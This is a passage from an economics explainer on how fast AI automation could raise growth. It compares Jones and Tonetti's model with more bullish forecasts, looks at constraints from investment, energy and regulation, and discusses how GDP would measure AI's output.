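Jones and Tonetti then work out how fast machines improve at the tasks they already do, compared with people at theirs. The steps for private business, with σ at 0.3, are these:

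1. The part of productivity growth that makes labour more effective was 2.3% a year.
2. Some of this came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. As with automated research tasks, each 1% cut in the tasks left to people makes their labour 1/(1 − σ) = 1.43% more effective. At an automation rate of 1.7%, that accounts for 2.4 points.
3. Almost nothing remains (−0.1 points) for people getting better at a given task, or for any other source of productivity.
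4. Total factor productivity grew 1.2% a year, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. Machines receive 35% of income, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The 3.6-point gap is a lower bound if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, as Jones and Tonetti assume. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

Automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity at that task starts to grow at the pace of machine improvement. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

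The task measurements are the weak point. If the true automation rate was half of what the AI system reported, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the central finding mostly disappears. The paper's January 2026 version estimated the gap at 5 points or more and included a warning that the automation estimates could change the results. Nobody has yet checked those estimates against an independent record of who or what did each task.

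### A slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for how the stock of ideas grows, with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas make machines better at every task they do, so it becomes worthwhile to automate more tasks. This automation raises output, and because a fixed share of output goes to research, research spending rises too. The last tasks take a long time to automate because machines are much worse at some tasks than at others.

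The model has two scenarios. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures are from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| | Past pace everywhere | Computer-industry pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
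| 2030 | | above 6% |
| 2040 | | nearly 10% |
| 2060 | income 13% above its old trend | infinite income shortly before this date |
| 2075 | 2.5% a year | |

Income in the right-hand column becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task, or if the share left to people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. At the past pace, there is no visible difference between these two cases for about 75 years.

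The projection for income in 2060 fell from 19% above trend in the January version to 13% above trend in the March version. Jones's slides from May raise growth on the faster path to 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a further version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

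The faster path also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, a rate the US economy did not sustain afterward. The path makes more sense as what would happen once machines everywhere began to improve that fast. The explosion takes about 40 years in the model, so a start in 2026 would put it in the mid-2060s.

### How fast is fast enough

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti's equations can put numbers on the required speed. When capital's share of income is steady and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year,

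growth of income per person = 0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ),

where *x* is the automation rate. A constant automation rate therefore gives constant growth, however high. For growth to keep accelerating, the set of tasks left to people has to halve in less and less time.

| Growth of income per person | Years for people's tasks to halve, σ = 0.3 | The same, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 22 | 31 |
| 10% a year | 10 | 15 |
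| 30% a year | 3.4 | 4.7 |

At the measured rate of 1.7% a year, the tasks left to people have been halving about every 41 years. For GDP to grow 30% a year, automation would have to be about twelve times as fast, and firms would have to build enough machines to do the newly automated tasks.

A second threshold determines whether automation speeds itself up. Jones and Tonetti compare the growth that new ideas bring with the growth in output that pays for the ideas. Total output grows about 3% a year in their calculation, so the strength of the loop is approximately

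(0.5% + 1.43*x*)/3%.

The feedback strength passes 1 when the automation rate *x* is 1.75%. The historical rate is just below that, and the computer industry's rate of 4% gives a strength of about 2. The paper's more exact figure for private business is a strength of 0.95, which leads to growth of 19% a year in the very long run if population grows 1% a year. A strength of 0.9 would lead to 9%, and if the strength is above 1, growth explodes. The strength was above 1 in the January version of the model and is below 1 in the March version, but their forecasts for the next few decades are similar. The threshold for *x* also depends on the elasticity σ. If σ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be 1.25%, and the economy would have passed it long ago.

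So the two teams do not disagree about the theory. They differ in three assumptions.

The pace of automation matters most. Jones and Tonetti base it on decades of industrial history, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate it to recent trends in AI. These sources can give very different rates. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research, given earlier, implies that the research work left to people halves roughly every hundred days, compared with every 41 years for tasks in private business.

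The two models also treat research differently. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so laboratories can't automate their work ahead of everyone else. In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automation is much further along in software research than in any other sector. Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that laboratories are well ahead, which supports Davidson and colleagues on this point.

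Lastly, Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas with a β of 3, while Davidson and colleagues give software and chips separate, much lower values of β. Letting all machines improve as computers do partly offsets this difference. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's model then explodes, but decades later.

Some critics reject the historical pace altogether. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to carry over what they learn from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely show it. On this view, if general-purpose robots can match a typical worker by around 2030, human labour stops being the weak link, and σ between people and machines no longer matters much. The blog forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's own example suggests slower adoption, since self-driving cars are still spreading more than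 20 years after they succeeded in the US government's 2005 desert race. But driving is only one task, and mistakes in it are unusually dangerous. The argument from general-purpose robots holds if they exist in large numbers, but the date for that is a guess.

### The case for 30% a year

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to some 30% a year. Their argument starts from the loop described earlier, in which output pays for more AI workers. They judged such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Others have since gone further. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30% a year and beyond, and an Anthropic researcher who expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

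Moll and Imas advise asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6%. At 30% a year, it would become 51 times as rich. That is not impossible, but few people who quote the 30% rate seem to realize it implies such a large increase.

**Physical investment.** In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy has capital worth 2.5 years of output, 5% of it wears out each year, and investment takes 20% of GDP. If capital has to grow as fast as output, the required investment is

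(growth rate + 5%) × 2.5.

Investment would have to be 25% of GDP for growth of 5%, 37.5% for 10% and 87.5% for 30%. No economy would invest that last share, so 30% growth requires machines that yield far more output per dollar. If the economy needed capital worth only 0.8 years of output, investing 28% of GDP would be enough for 30% growth. Robots that build robots might make this possible, but today's mix of buildings, roads and machinery is far from that ratio.

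How saving will respond to automation is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that growth in a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde takes one of these two values, depending on that response. The gap of more than nine percentage points comes from saving behavior rather than AI's capabilities.

**Energy and land.** Thirty years of 30% annual growth multiplies output about 2,600 times. If energy use rose in proportion from today's roughly 20 terawatts, it would reach around 30% of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Energy would become a weak link long before that, unless growth needed much less of it per dollar. After ten years, however, output is only 14 times as high, so a shortage of energy is a better argument against 30% growth lasting for decades than against its happening at all. Power stations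 and grids take years to build, though, which could delay the start. Land could also become a weak link, since its share of income is small today but could rise once everything else is cheap.

**Regulation.** A task that the law requires a person to do remains a weak link even if machines could do it. Suppose such laws protect work that now makes up 5% of GDP, and machines do everything else without limit. With σ at 0.3, output can rise at most 3.6-fold if the number of people in protected jobs stays the same. If labour now receives 60% of income and all other workers move into those jobs, each protected task gets 12 times as many people and the limit rises to 43-fold. An economy growing 30% a year would reach the first limit in five years and the second in 14. Rules covering a small part of the economy could therefore stop an explosion but still allow a very large boom. Governments might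 also relax the rules as the output lost to them grew.

Slow adoption could delay AI's effect on GDP growth. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until about 1920. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38% a year for another 20. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. AI may spread faster because most of its users already own the device it runs on. But a chatbot is easier to adopt than a redesigned factory or hospital, and most of the gains from electricity came only after factories were redesigned.

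Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalised this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, call the technology transformative, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

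If they are right, a faster software loop would do little for *x*. The history of electricity supports them. But competition can shorten the delay that institutions impose, since a firm that reorganises around a cheap new technology can undercut those that do not. The larger AI's advantage, the stronger this pressure. Jones and Tonetti measure tasks that firms have automated, so their 1.7% a year already includes past delays from regulation, investment and habit. Starting from their slow path and then subtracting more for slow adoption counts those delays twice and gives too low a figure.

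### What economists now forecast

In the lowest well-known estimate, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, these gains would raise output by roughly 1% and 7%. Both calculations predate the coding agents discussed in the previous section.

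In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anthropic Institute, 2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues set out three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. They also surveyed US adults, whose median expectations for AI fit the middle scenario, in which GDP rises by 8%.

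Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They think double-digit growth requires several things at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on automated goods instead of on personal services or scarce materials. Somebody must buy the output, and somebody must invest to produce it. AI must also speed up research dramatically without causing cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value. They have bet that US income per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033.

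| Source | Growth or gain from AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | less than 0.1 points a year | decade from 2024 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | decade from 2024 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | less than 0.5 points | by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | growth of 2.5% a year | by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | growth of 4–5% a year | next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | growth of nearly 10% a year | by 2040 |
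| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | growth of 15% a year | by 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | growth of at least 30% a year | by 2040 |

Much of this range comes from different assumptions about how much AI will be able to do, and when. An estimate that assumes AI does half of all cognitive work by 2030 doesn't conflict with one that assumes it does a twentieth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide between the two groups largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting expectations may differ more about the world than about AI.

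For the next ten years, growth somewhat above the historical 2% seems easier to defend than the estimates at either end of the table. The low estimates assume that AI will do little more than it could in 2024. The highest require automation to reach physical work within a few years and investment on a scale that no large economy has sustained.

### What GDP statistics would record

For several reasons, some of AI's output would not appear in GDP even if everyone agreed it was valuable. Moll and Imas point out that GDP may not fully capture the gains in people's welfare.

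Free services add nothing directly to GDP. Suppose a household pays a lawyer $5,000 a year for ten letters, then switches to writing them with a $240 AI subscription. Real output does not fall if statisticians treat an AI letter as the same product at a lower price, but if they treat it as a different product, the household's real spending on letters drops by $4,760 even though it has the same letters. The lawyer may use the freed time to produce something else, which would be a separate gain.

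When a firm buys AI from another firm to make its products, the AI is an intermediate input, and GDP counts it only through the value of the final products. A firm's own research counts as investment, but statisticians value it largely by what it costs. If AI makes a laboratory ten times as productive on the same budget, the recorded investment barely changes. The effect reaches GDP when better products go on sale, but GDP captures it fully only if price indices adjust for their quality. New products often enter these indices late, after their steepest price falls.

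Health is another gap, because GDP counts what a treatment costs but not the extra years of life it provides. The Conversable Economist post notes that discussions of AI focus much more on jobs and output than on health, where AI might help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer.

GDP can also rise before AI has made anyone more productive. A $100 billion data centre that includes $60 billion of imported equipment adds $40 billion to GDP during construction, whether or not revenue from its AI systems ever covers the cost.

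Mismeasurement does not explain the falling share of software in the earlier example. When a product becomes so plentiful that one more unit is worth almost nothing, further growth in it should carry little weight in GDP. Optimists who blame measurement for slow growth need to show which valuable output GDP omits, and sceptics who cite flat GDP need to show that it omits little of value.

Investment should rise before GDP growth does, because an economy has to build machines before it can use them. By the arithmetic above, sustaining 5% growth would require investing about a quarter of GDP, up from a fifth, unless machines became much more productive. Electricity use should rise along with investment. Both would also rise in an investment bubble, so increases in them wouldn't prove that faster growth will follow.

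The labour market would give a clearer signal. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while in the modest scenario unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. Prices would show whether the weak links still limit growth. If elderly care, building repairs and schooling keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, people are still the bottleneck in those services, however cheap software becomes. If their prices start to fall relative to wages, with no drop in quality and no new subsidy, machines have begun to do the work that has held growth back.
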